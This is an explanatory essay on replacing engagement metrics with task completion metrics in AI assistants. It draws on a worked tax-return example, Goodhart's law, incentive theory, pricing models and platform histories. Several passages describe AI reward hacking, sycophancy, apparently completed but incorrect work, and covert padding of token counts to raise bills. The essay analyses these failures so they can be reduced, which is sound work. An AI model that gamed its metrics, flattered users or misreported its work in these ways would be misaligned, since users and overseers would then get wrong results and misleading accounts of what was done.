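# Replacing engagement metrics with task completion in AI products

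## Engagement, task completion and the three places where a metric acts

An engagement metric, such as clicks, time spent, conversation length or messages sent, measures how much people use a product. A task completion metric measures whether the product did what the user asked. Companies that make AI assistants, tutors, coding tools and companion chatbots use these metrics to decide what to build. The usual complaint about engagement metrics is that a product can raise them by keeping people around for longer than is good for them, if necessary by manipulation, which means influencing people through deception, pressure or their weaknesses instead of reasons they would accept. Counting finished tasks instead seems like a remedy, and OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about their clicks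 or time spent. How well this works depends on who or what decides that a task is finished, and on what the company does with the number.

### One tax return, six scores

Suppose someone with a year of large medical bills asks a chatbot to prepare a US federal tax return. The law lets some taxpayers deduct such bills, but only the part that no insurer paid back. Three assistants might handle the request like this (the figures are invented):

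| | Careful assistant | Hasty assistant | Chatty assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Asks about insurance, then fills in the form | Fills in the form without asking | Talks pleasantly about deductions, finishes nothing |
| Minutes spent | 14 | 5 | 40 |
| Messages from the user | 9 | 3 | 31 |
| User returns next week | No | No | Yes |
| Thumbs-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Form submitted | Yes | Yes | No |
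| Form correct | Yes | No | No form |

Minutes and messages are engagement metrics, and the chatty assistant scores higher on both. The repeat visit counts toward retention, the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. Companies often read retention as a sign of usefulness, and sometimes it is one, but here the user comes back because the return is still unfinished. In 2010, Google researchers proposed a scheme called HEART for sorting such metrics. Learning Loop's glossary entry *HEART Framework* lists its categories as happiness, engagement, adoption, retention and task success. A team doesn't have to use them all. According to GV's *How to choose the right UX metrics for your product*, engagement may mean little for a product people have to use every day for work, and task success or happiness may fit better.

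All three assistants get a thumbs-up, which records what the user thinks at that moment. Taxpayers often can't judge well. In a survey covered by The Tax Adviser's *AI loses ground to pros* (2026), only 42% of respondents felt confident they could file their own taxes correctly. An assistant can also earn a good rating through sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

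"Form submitted" and "form correct" are both task completion metrics, and a form can satisfy the first but not the second for years. The IRS, the American tax authority, automatically validates each electronic return and accepts or rejects it within 24 hours. TurboTax's *What does Accepted mean?* explains to customers that an accepted return has passed an initial inspection of details like the Social Security number, and that a deeper look may follow. An inflated medical deduction could well pass that inspection. The IRS can generally audit returns from the last three years. HMRC, the British tax authority, describes its own regime as "process now-check later" in its staff manual *Enquiries into Tax Returns*. The hasty assistant's work is a case of apparent completion, in which the metric records a task as finished whether or not the user's need was met.

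A task completion score depends on how "correct" is defined. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, built by a Columbia University group, has AI agents prepare federal returns for 55 fictional taxpayers and scores the results in three ways. The best model got 91.9% of the checked fields right. The best score for the final outcome of the return was 81.8%. When only returns with every checked field right counted, the best model scored 64.0%, and its error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its own average. The definition matters as much in corporate tax research, where the leading model on Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* scored 77.64% in September 2026 with partial credit and 49.22% when an answer had to pass every check.

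TaxLab also shows why fewer messages are not always better. It withholds some facts from the agent, which can get them only by asking a simulated taxpayer specific questions. An agent that skips these questions has a shorter conversation but has to guess the missing facts.

An outcome metric measures the later result that the task was meant to serve. For this taxpayer, that might be paying the right amount and never hearing about it again. For someone who wanted to learn how to file, it would be filing unaided next spring. A perfect return prepared by the careful assistant would not show whether they could do that.

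### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each row of scores in the table is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something valued but hard to measure. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. People now use the name "Goodhart's law" for the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people or systems are pushed to raise it.

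There is more than one way for this to happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, takes over a list of four mechanisms from the researchers Manheim and Garrabrant:

- *Regressional.* The proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so picking the highest scores also picks the cases where the proxy flatters. Among the best-rated tax conversations, some will have earned their ratings by charm.
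- *Extremal.* Hard optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation held. Nine messages may be a sign of more care than three, while 200 messages are a sign of something else.
- *Causal.* The proxy and the goal go together without the proxy producing the goal. Satisfied users come back, but a reminder that brings users back does not make them satisfied.
- *Adversarial.* Somebody who stands to gain from the number works to raise it, for instance by submitting forms before they are ready.

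El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure M too far is useless for the goal G, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In the strong form, as a threshold m rises, the average value of G among cases where M exceeds m falls towards the lowest value G can take. They prove that the result depends on the tail of the discrepancy between M and G, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If huge gaps are vanishingly rare, a very high M mostly reflects a high G, but if they are fairly common, the highest values of M come mainly from the gap. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which M becomes less and less informative but G still reaches its maximum.

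So the law does not rule out every proxy. For the tax assistant, the mathematics suggests checking how wrong a return can be and still count as done, and how often such errors occur.

### Dashboard, reward, price

A company can put the same metric to work at three levels, and the pressure on it differs at each.

On a dashboard, the metric helps people decide which version of a product to ship. They usually use an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares a metric. A company might send half of its tax users to the careful assistant and half to the chatty one, then compare average minutes of use. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the assistants. The test cannot reveal effects that the company doesn't measure or that appear after the test ends, so it would miss an audit two years later for both reasons.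 People still read the result, though, and can overrule it if the winning version looks bad to them.

When a metric is used as a reward, it trains the model through reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries different responses, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a conversation, the reward often comes only at the end, so the algorithm estimates how much each earlier choice contributed. If the reward comes from the product's users, through their ratings or what they do next, the method is called RL from user feedback. No product manager reviews each adjustment, so any loophole that earns a high reward is liable to spread through the model's behaviour. Reward hacking means exploiting such a loophole to earn a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

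When a metric is used as the basis for pricing, it determines the vendor's revenue. A vendor can charge for access, time or volume of use, or for each result delivered, which is called outcome-based pricing. If a vendor sells tax help at a price per submitted return, "submitted" becomes a contract term, and a looser definition benefits the vendor at the customer's expense.

The metrics at the three levels can differ. A firm could track completed tasks on its dashboard, train its model on thumbs-up ratings and earn its revenue from monthly subscriptions, which depend on retention. A company's announcement that it now cares about completion doesn't show which of the three has changed.

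### Task success before chatbots

Engineers of spoken dialogue systems, the telephone programs that looked up trains or read out email, were judging their work by completed tasks in the 1990s. They soon found that completion alone was not enough. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a formula that combines it with the trouble a conversation causes:

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

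Here κ (kappa) measures task success. The evaluators list the facts that a conversation has to settle, such as departure city and time, and compare what the system and the user ended up with against an answer key. Then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of facts that match and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. The function N puts κ and the costs on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. To set the weights α and wᵢ, the evaluators collect users' satisfaction ratings and use linear regression to find how strongly success and each cost predict them.

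Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data on two train timetable agents, each with eight users. Agent A confirmed every detail with a yes-or-no question, while Agent B folded its confirmations into the next question. Agent A was more successful, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66, but its conversations contained an average of 27 repair utterances against about 10. Users gave Agent A a satisfaction score of 2 and Agent B a score of 3.5. The regression produced a weight of 0.40 on success and 0.78 on repairs, which gave Agent B the higher overall score, 0.44 against −0.44, although the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When the weights are based on user satisfaction, an agent that gets more journeys wrong can therefore score higher because its conversations need fewer repairs. Walker and colleagues also acknowledged that κ does not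 rise when an agent finds a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one.

*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of the field, still describes PARADISE as a widely used baseline. It was also used early on for training as well as evaluation. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, which first appeared in 2000, Walker (2011) used a PARADISE score as the reward for ELVIS, a system that read email over the phone. Walker argued that satisfaction, completion or user effort would each make a poor reward alone. After ELVIS was trained on 219 conversations, six new users were more satisfied with it. Callers wrote down the facts they had found, which Walker could have checked against an answer key. Walker instead used the callers' own yes or no on whether they had finished, because earlier work had found that perceived success predicted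 satisfaction better, so a caller who unknowingly came away with the wrong meeting time would have counted as a success.

Later systems often used a simpler reward. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gave a telephone guide to restaurants in Cambridge 20 points for success and took away one for every turn. A success in six turns scores 14 and a failure in six scores −6. But a success that takes 25 turns scores −5, which is worse than a failure after two, so training on this reward could teach a system to give up early on difficult callers.

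Su and colleagues also show that success is hard to define. In one of their examples, the instructions tell a user to get a restaurant's phone number and address. The user asks only for the number, gets it and rates the dialogue a success, but the dialogue fails the objective check. Outside the laboratory, this check is usually unavailable because nobody knows in advance what a real caller wants. Callers' ratings are also often inaccurate or missing.

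### The opposite sign

A chat for company has no set task to complete, so designers of social chatbots needed a different measure of success. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as an AI companion. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measured its success by conversation-turns per session, alongside the number of active users. An extra turn therefore raised XiaoIce's score, whereas it took a point off the Cambridge restaurant guide's. XiaoIce's average rose from 5 turns per session in the first generation to 23 in the fourth, and stayed there as the number of users grew to 660 million.

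Zhou and colleagues knew that the metric could be gamed. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, so they averaged over long periods, typically one to six months, reasoning that bored users would stop coming. They also accepted that skills for completing tasks often lower the metric in the short term, since an efficient assistant needs fewer turns, but they expected those skills to strengthen the bond with users over time. The long average does protect against tricks that drive users away, but not against tricks that make them stay.

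The idea that a long conversation is a good one remained an assumption. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), an earlier account of the system, treats long sessions as evidence of value to users, including one of 7,151 turns that lasted more than 29 hours. Zhou and colleagues report the same record and mention that they had set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to protect users' health.

### Two separate questions

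Whether measuring completed tasks instead of conversation turns reduces manipulation is one question and what other problems it might cause is another, and evidence on one does not settle the other.

According to the informal definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), an incentive for a behaviour exists if that behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. The paper's example is a recommender that maximises engagement by steering people into a long video series, which they then keep watching because of the time they have already put in. A system may not act on an incentive, because training may be too short or the system too weak to discover the behaviour. Good behaviour therefore does not prove that the incentive has gone, and neither does a change of metric. Rewarding completed tasks removes the gain from keeping a user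 whose task is done, but if the system relies on the user to report whether it is done, it can still gain by persuading the user to say yes.

The other question is what new failure appears, even if manipulation has stopped entirely. The hasty tax assistant doesn't deceive its user on purpose, and the session ends after five minutes. The company's dashboard would show the task as finished even though the return contains an error. To find the error, the company would need a metric it wasn't already trying to raise, such as the results of an accountant's check on a random sample of returns.

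## What incentive theory predicts when one measure replaces another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when a worker's pay depends on only part of the job. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, the opponents can be right even if the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

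### Finishing against checking

An agent in this model divides effort among several activities, adding effort to each until the burden of a little more would equal the reward. The crucial assumption is how effort on one activity affects the burden of effort on another. If it increases that burden, for instance because time is limited, the two activities are substitutes. A bigger reward for the first then reduces effort on the second, even if the second's reward stays the same.

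For the tax assistant, let m be effort on finishing the request, which a task completion metric measures. Let u be unmeasured effort on checking facts or teaching the user. Suppose the assistant receives a reward of bm + u, where b is the strength of the completion metric, and a penalty for effort of ½m² + ½u² + 0.5mu. The penalty can represent computing time or space in an answer of limited length. The reward for u represents the care the assistant takes anyway, perhaps because of earlier training. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers teach some thinking skills without extra pay.

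The assistant chooses m and u to make reward minus cost as large as possible. At the best choice a small change in either one gains nothing, so both derivatives equal zero:

- for m: b − m − 0.5u = 0
- for u: 1 − u − 0.5m = 0

Solving the pair gives m = (4b − 2)/3 and u = (4 − 2b)/3, as long as b lies between 0.5 and 2. If the user's true benefit is m + 3u, a stronger completion metric has this effect:

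| | b = 1 | b = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on finishing (m) | 0.67 | 1.73 |
| Effort on checking or teaching (u) | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| User's benefit (m + 3u) | 2.67 | 2.13 |

A dashboard that tracks only m would show a rise of 160% while the user's benefit falls by a fifth.

The result reverses if most of the benefit comes from m. If the benefit is 3m + u, the same change in b raises the benefit from 2.67 to 5.33. Under this cost function, each extra unit of m reduces u by half a unit, so a stronger reward hurts only users who value u more than twice as much as m. Someone renewing a parking permit probably doesn't value u that highly.

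It also reverses if the two efforts are complements, so that work on one makes the other easier. If the last term of the cost is changed to −0.5mu, m rises from 2 to 3.07, u rises from 2 to 2.53, and the benefit m + 3u rises from 8 to 10.67. This could happen if the tax authority rejected every return with a missing fact, because the assistant would then have to ask its questions to finish.

The example works only for moderate changes. Its benefit formula favours lowering b to 0.5, where the assistant puts no effort into finishing and the user's benefit is 3, but a real user gets nothing from a return that nobody completes. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat the opposite case, in which the unmeasured part is indispensable. A homeowner can measure a contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor minds only the total amount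 of effort, so will put all of it into speed if there is any bonus for finishing on time. A fixed wage is then better than any bonus, provided the contractor will do some work for a fixed wage.

One remedy is to weaken the reward. Another is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another. An AI company could have a second model check returns, without rewarding that model for completing them. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker can often trade attention to detail for speed within a single task.

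*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI systems. The agent divides a fixed computation budget among many dimensions of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than would be ideal, and usually puts in less. They also argue that the gap widens as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If all pairs interact, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and twenty at least 210.

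Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, but that conclusion depends largely on their assumptions. They assume that the budget is fixed and that effort on one dimension never improves another, so efforts always compete and never complement each other. Whether finishing and checking compete in a given product has to be tested empirically.

### Users who stay longer than they want to

Whereas the multitask model traces the problem to the agent, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, trace it to the user. They assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy, and compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest who emptied it would rather have stopped.

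The user in their model has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model counts its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Separately, with probability p, the item appeals to system 1 and the user automatically goes on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Each item is worth v on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterwards, and each uses up time worth W elsewhere. For a user who visits at all, the expected session length T and net benefit S are:

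T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the part that follows. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. Without moreishness, the user consumes 5 items on average and gains 10. The platform then makes a change that doubles sessions to 10 items. If the new content holds system 2's interest for longer (q = 0.9), the benefit doubles to 20. If the content has become moreish instead (p = 5/6), the benefit halves to 5. Session length is the same in both cases, so a well-meaning platform that relies on it cannot tell which has happened.

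If moreishness keeps increasing, sessions grow to 15 items, at which point the user's benefit is zero. Any further increase makes the user stop coming. This limit assumes that users correctly foresee how a visit will go. Users who underestimate the pull of system 1 could keep returning even though their visits leave them worse off.

This objection applies only partly to task completion. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while being worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough. A metric that gives no credit for extra time removes the direct reward for both.

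A company can still gain from prolonging use, depending on how it measures task completion. If it tracks the number of completed tasks, an assistant can end each answer by offering another small task, much as a feed offers another item, and each offer the user accepts on impulse raises the total. Tracking the share of requests completed weakens this incentive, though easy extra tasks would still raise that share.

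People can make requests on impulse. A student who asks for a finished essay at midnight may have wanted, a week earlier, to learn to write it. An assistant that delivers the essay has inferred a preference from behaviour, just as an engagement-based feed does. An automatic check doesn't help here, because it tests whether the assistant did what the user asked, not whether the request reflected the user's longer-term goals.

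Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look for information outside the session. A platform could ask people how much time they had wanted to spend and compare that with the time they spent, or watch for sessions that get longer while fewer people visit. For an assistant, the equivalent might be to ask a sample of users a week later whether they are glad it did the task for them.

### Four ways to earn money from one tax return

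The three tax assistants described earlier used 9 messages (careful), 3 (hasty) and 31 (chatty), and only the first two submitted a return. Suppose that each message costs the company that runs them 2 cents in computing. The table shows its profit under four invented price schemes:

| Source of revenue | Careful | Hasty | Chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, 5 cents a message | $0.27 | $0.09 | $0.93 |
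| Subscription, $20 a month | $19.82 | $19.94 | $19.38 |
| Charge for use, 20 cents a message | $1.62 | $0.54 | $5.58 |
| Charge for results, $5 a submitted return | $4.82 | $4.94 | −$0.62 |

The careful assistant doesn't rank first under any of the four revenue models. Advertising and usage fees favour the longest conversation, while the other two favour the shortest acceptable one. Price changes don't alter this ranking as long as advertising or usage fees bring in more per message than the message costs.

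Real advertising is more complicated because ads can drive users away. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model an assistant that decides for each query whether to show a non-paying user an ad. An ad brings in money immediately, but an ad-free answer improves the user's experience, which makes them more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The best policy is to show an ad only if its revenue exceeds the future value lost. This cutoff shifts towards ad-free answers when competition is stronger or users dislike ads more. In a simulation with 500 users over 20 periods, showing ads every time produced early revenue but left fewer users and subscribers. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) gives some support to the assumption that ads put people off, finding that intrusive advertising reduced engagement in AI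 search.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, study a monopolist that sets the quality, advertising and price of each plan together. They assume that ads make answers less useful, because recommendations become biased or users withhold private information, and that better answers make the ads more valuable. Under pure subscription, the half of consumers who value quality least get no useful service. Advertising revenue can make it profitable to serve some of them. In one example consistent with their formulas, where full advertising halves the usefulness of an answer, 30% of consumers get no useful service, 40% get a useful plan with full advertising, about 14% get a plan with some advertising, and about 16% get a plan without ads. Some users of the fully advertised plans gain. Everyone on a plan with less advertising loses, including subscribers who never see an ad, because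 the plans in the middle get worse and the company can therefore charge more for the best one. Ji and colleagues also find cases in which a moderate cap on advertising serves consumers better than either a ban or no limit.

Neither model includes conversation length or task completion. Zhang and colleagues let the assistant choose only whether to attach an ad, and Ji and colleagues represent answer quality as a single number. Their results therefore concern how many ads people see and what they pay. They do not establish that a company funded by advertising will build a chatty assistant, or that one funded by subscriptions won't.

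The subscription row in the table covers one month. Over a longer period the company needs renewals, so it has a reason to prefer the chatty assistant, the only one whose user comes back. The main version of Zhang and colleagues' model excludes this incentive by assuming that subscribers never leave. Actual subscriptions also tend to limit use. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a survey of AI pricing, found that 16 of the 29 AI companies with visible prices sold a subscription with a usage quota. A quota limits what heavy users cost and may also make heavy use profitable again if people who reach the limit buy a larger plan. A product can combine several of these incentives, as ChatGPT does by selling both subscriptions and advertising.

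Providers that charge for use usually charge per token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows formally that the provider's revenue is then proportional to the number of tokens it reports, so the provider has a reason to overstate that number. The provider could also make the answers longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways of doing this covertly, and all of them substantially increased the bill while largely preserving the usefulness of the output. A completion metric would not detect this exploitation, because the customer's task still gets done.

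Charging for results removes the reward for padding, but it requires a result that both sides can verify. In the same pricing survey, only one of 52 AI companies, the customer service firm Sierra, advertised such a scheme. The scheme's rarity may not mean it works badly. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Teaming Up with AI* that early practices can become industry norms without being best for society, and they think AI pricing is arguably an example.

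*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a switch from rewarding use to rewarding results. One language model played an employee supervising a second model on software repairs. Under the first policy, its instructions encouraged it to keep asking for more work. Under the second, they told it to get a correct result cheaply. Independent tests judged the repairs. The second policy cut average use from 21,100 tokens to 9,400, while overall success barely changed, from 48.8% to 48.2%. But success rose on easy and medium repairs and fell from 39.8% to 25.0% on hard ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, the second policy did better even on the hard group. Because the instructions dictated the behaviour, the simulation shows the effects of stopping early but does not show that a payment scheme would cause it.

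However, measuring task completion against cost may discourage work on hard tasks. Xu and colleagues define their objective as verified successes divided by computing cost. Further work improves that ratio only if it yields more successes per dollar than the average so far. A system that solves ten easy tasks per dollar would lower its score by spending another dollar to solve five hard ones, even if each hard task were worth a hundred dollars to the customer.

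As a safeguard, they propose fining anyone who approves defective work. If an audit catches a share p of the defects, the fine F should satisfy pF = D, where D is the damage each defect causes. If a defect causes $300 of damage and the audit catches one in ten, the fine would be $3,000. Under idealised conditions, including that the company can collect the fine, the person approving the work then has the same reason to check it as society does. Even a much smaller penalty would change the ranking in the tax table. The hasty assistant earns only 12 cents more per submitted return than the careful one, so any expected penalty above 12 cents for a wrong return makes care more profitable.

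### Predictions

Together, the models suggest several things to look for in real products.

1. When a company stops rewarding time and messages, tactics that keep users around after they have what they came for should become less common. If they persist, retention or revenue probably still rewards them.
2. New failures should appear in whatever the completion check leaves out, and they should grow as the company puts more weight on the metric. Hard requests should suffer before easy ones, so an average can hide the damage.
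3. Where checking or teaching helps to finish the task, there should be little damage or even an improvement. A large loss in such a product would count against the multitask explanation.
4. If the user's approval decides whether a task counts as complete, flattery and persuasion should survive the change of metric. Independent checks should reduce them, but should not protect users from requests they later regret.
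5. Penalties for failures that come to light later should bring back some of the missing care, provided that somebody looks for those failures often enough.

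## Search engines and social feeds that moved away from clicks

People usually come to a search engine with a task, such as finding a phone number, and want to finish it quickly. Many open a social feed with no task in mind. The companies behind both began by counting queries, clicks and views, learned that these counts can rise when the product gets worse, and tried to replace them.

### A bug that raised Bing's revenue

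During an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user went up by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked relevant compared with the search results. Microsoft's executives had made Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search long-term goals, so the bug counted as a success by those measures.

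Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, explained the result by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, Bing sets the number of users in each group, so a product change can affect only sessions per user and queries per session. Bing wanted sessions per user to rise, assuming that satisfied people come back with new questions. It wanted queries per session to fall, provided that people still found what they needed. Queries per task would have been a better measure, but a search engine can't easily tell where one task ends and the next begins.

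The total number of queries can rise even when search gets worse. In a hypothetical month, a thousand users with 10 sessions each and 2 queries per session make 20,000 queries. If a bug raises queries per session to 2.3 and lowers sessions per user to 9.8, the total rises almost 13%, to 22,540, although both factors have moved in the wrong direction.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judged experiments. This retention metric suits search better than many other products, because people bring their own questions to a search engine and can take the next one to a competitor if the results are bad. But the metric hardly moves. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi reports that the effects of thousands of Bing experiments on sessions per user clustered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25%, so the company would treat a 2% gain as a probable error.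 A change that slightly annoys everyone could easily go unnoticed in this metric, while the resulting rise in queries or revenue would be clear and look like an improvement.

### Leaving without a click

Queries per session also falls when people give up, so a search engine needs a way to recognise success. One such measure is time to success, the time from a query to the first click that seems to satisfy the user, for instance because the user doesn't return to the results soon afterwards. The Bing bug would probably have lengthened this time, since people had to search again before they found anything.

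Time to success depends on a click, however, and many searches no longer need one because the results page may show the weather, a definition or a football score. Search engineers call it "good abandonment" when someone leaves without clicking because the answer was on the page. Counting every exit without a click as a failure penalises the search engine for answering immediately, but counting them all as successes rewards it for results too poor to click on.

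A search that ends without a click can be a success or a failure. Suppose three people look up a pharmacy's opening hours. One reads "open until 8" on the results page and gets there in time. Another sees nothing useful and phones a friend. The third also reads "open until 8", drives over and finds the pharmacy closed. The company's records show the same thing for all three: one query, no click and no further activity. The company could ask a sample of users whether they found what they needed. This would identify the second person but not the third, who still believed the answer when the survey appeared. To find the third, the company would have to check the answer against the pharmacy's real hours. Customer service companies have the same problem when they count a silent customer as a satisfied one.

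### YouTube's three measures

YouTube originally recommended videos that attracted clicks. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos of fans talking in their bedrooms before finding the match, and the system would credit all of them. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. YouTube said the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, often with suggestive thumbnails, and that more viewing was a sign of happier viewers and meant more revenue for creators. Views immediately dropped by 20%, according to YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendations, but the company accepted the loss. By October 2012 it was also ranking search results by watch time, and it reported that people were clicking less and watching more.

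Creators looked for ways to exploit the new metric. Some made their videos shorter so viewers would watch a larger percentage, and others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this wouldn't work, because the system rewarded a video for its contribution to the viewer's whole session on the site, including whatever the viewer watched next.

The change removed the reward for misleading thumbnails but introduced one for keeping people on the site, as the incentive models would predict when one engagement metric replaces another. Critics inside and outside the company said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, Fortune (2019) reported. Some of YouTube's engineers worried instead about viewers who felt they had wasted their time. Jim McFadden told reporters that too many people felt this way about their evenings of sports highlights and makeup tutorials,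 according to a late 2017 Arab News article.

In January of that year, YouTube had started using a large survey to find videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently. In the version it described in 2021, viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent watching videos they rate four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. YouTube checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data.

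YouTube kept its older metrics after it introduced satisfaction surveys. Maximising viewing time was still its chief goal at the time of the Arab News article. In 2019 Fortune described two newer internal measures, total time on the site and "quality watch time", which also influenced search results and advertising. Search Engine Journal, citing a YouTube employee, describes satisfaction surveys as one signal alongside clicks and watch time.

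YouTube found that asking viewers to rate videos was not enough for subjects like news and medicine, because viewers may be satisfied with a video that misinforms them. Its executives admitted in 2017 that if somebody rated a video about a faked moon landing among the week's best, the system would recommend it more widely. The company therefore has human evaluators judge the accuracy and expertise of videos on these subjects, and trains a model to extend their judgments to the whole site. It also demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules, even if some viewers like them. After YouTube introduced this demotion in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

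### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour posts that start conversations between friends and relatives over videos and articles that people look at passively. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result but get more from it. The company called its objective "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It couldn't observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so it relied on actions such as comments and reshares, which take more effort than scrolling past.

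This choice had some basis. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence collected at a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Participants with industry experience broadly agreed that active responses, such as long comments, are better than passive ones at predicting whether people will keep using a platform. However, people also write long comments when they are angry.

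Facebook kept the old ranking for some users so that it could compare them with everyone else, who got the Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) ranking. Cunningham and colleagues found the results in leaked company documents. MSI increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. A later analysis looked at whether people found their feed satisfying, relevant and full of the people who mattered to them, and the effects were barely significant or not significant.

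Other leaked analyses showed that the posts about politics and health that got the most engagement tended to be low quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. It had built MSI on those signals three years earlier.

Comparisons between groups of users also leave out the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that these people learn from engagement-based ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. If politicians and publishers learn to write posts that provoke comments, users in the comparison group will see those posts too, so the experiment would underestimate the harm. It could equally underestimate the benefit of a metric that encouraged better posts.

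### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they valued. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They were not assigned to use one feed or the other over time, so the study measured immediate reactions and not lasting effects.

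The table gives differences in units of standard deviation (SD), which is based on how much the answers vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

| | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
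| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see more such political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the engagement-based selection slightly better than the newest tweets. For political tweets they liked it less, even though the company's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on Twitter. Comparing both feeds for the same users helps rule out the explanation that people simply follow angry accounts, since the newest-first feed came from those accounts too.

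Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

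A small change to the simulation avoided much of this. When several tweets had the same score, the researchers chose the less hostile ones rather than random ones. Hostile content fell sharply, without increasing exposure to the user's own side. Both versions could choose from only about twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had already selected. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might find polite opponents whom users would be glad to read.

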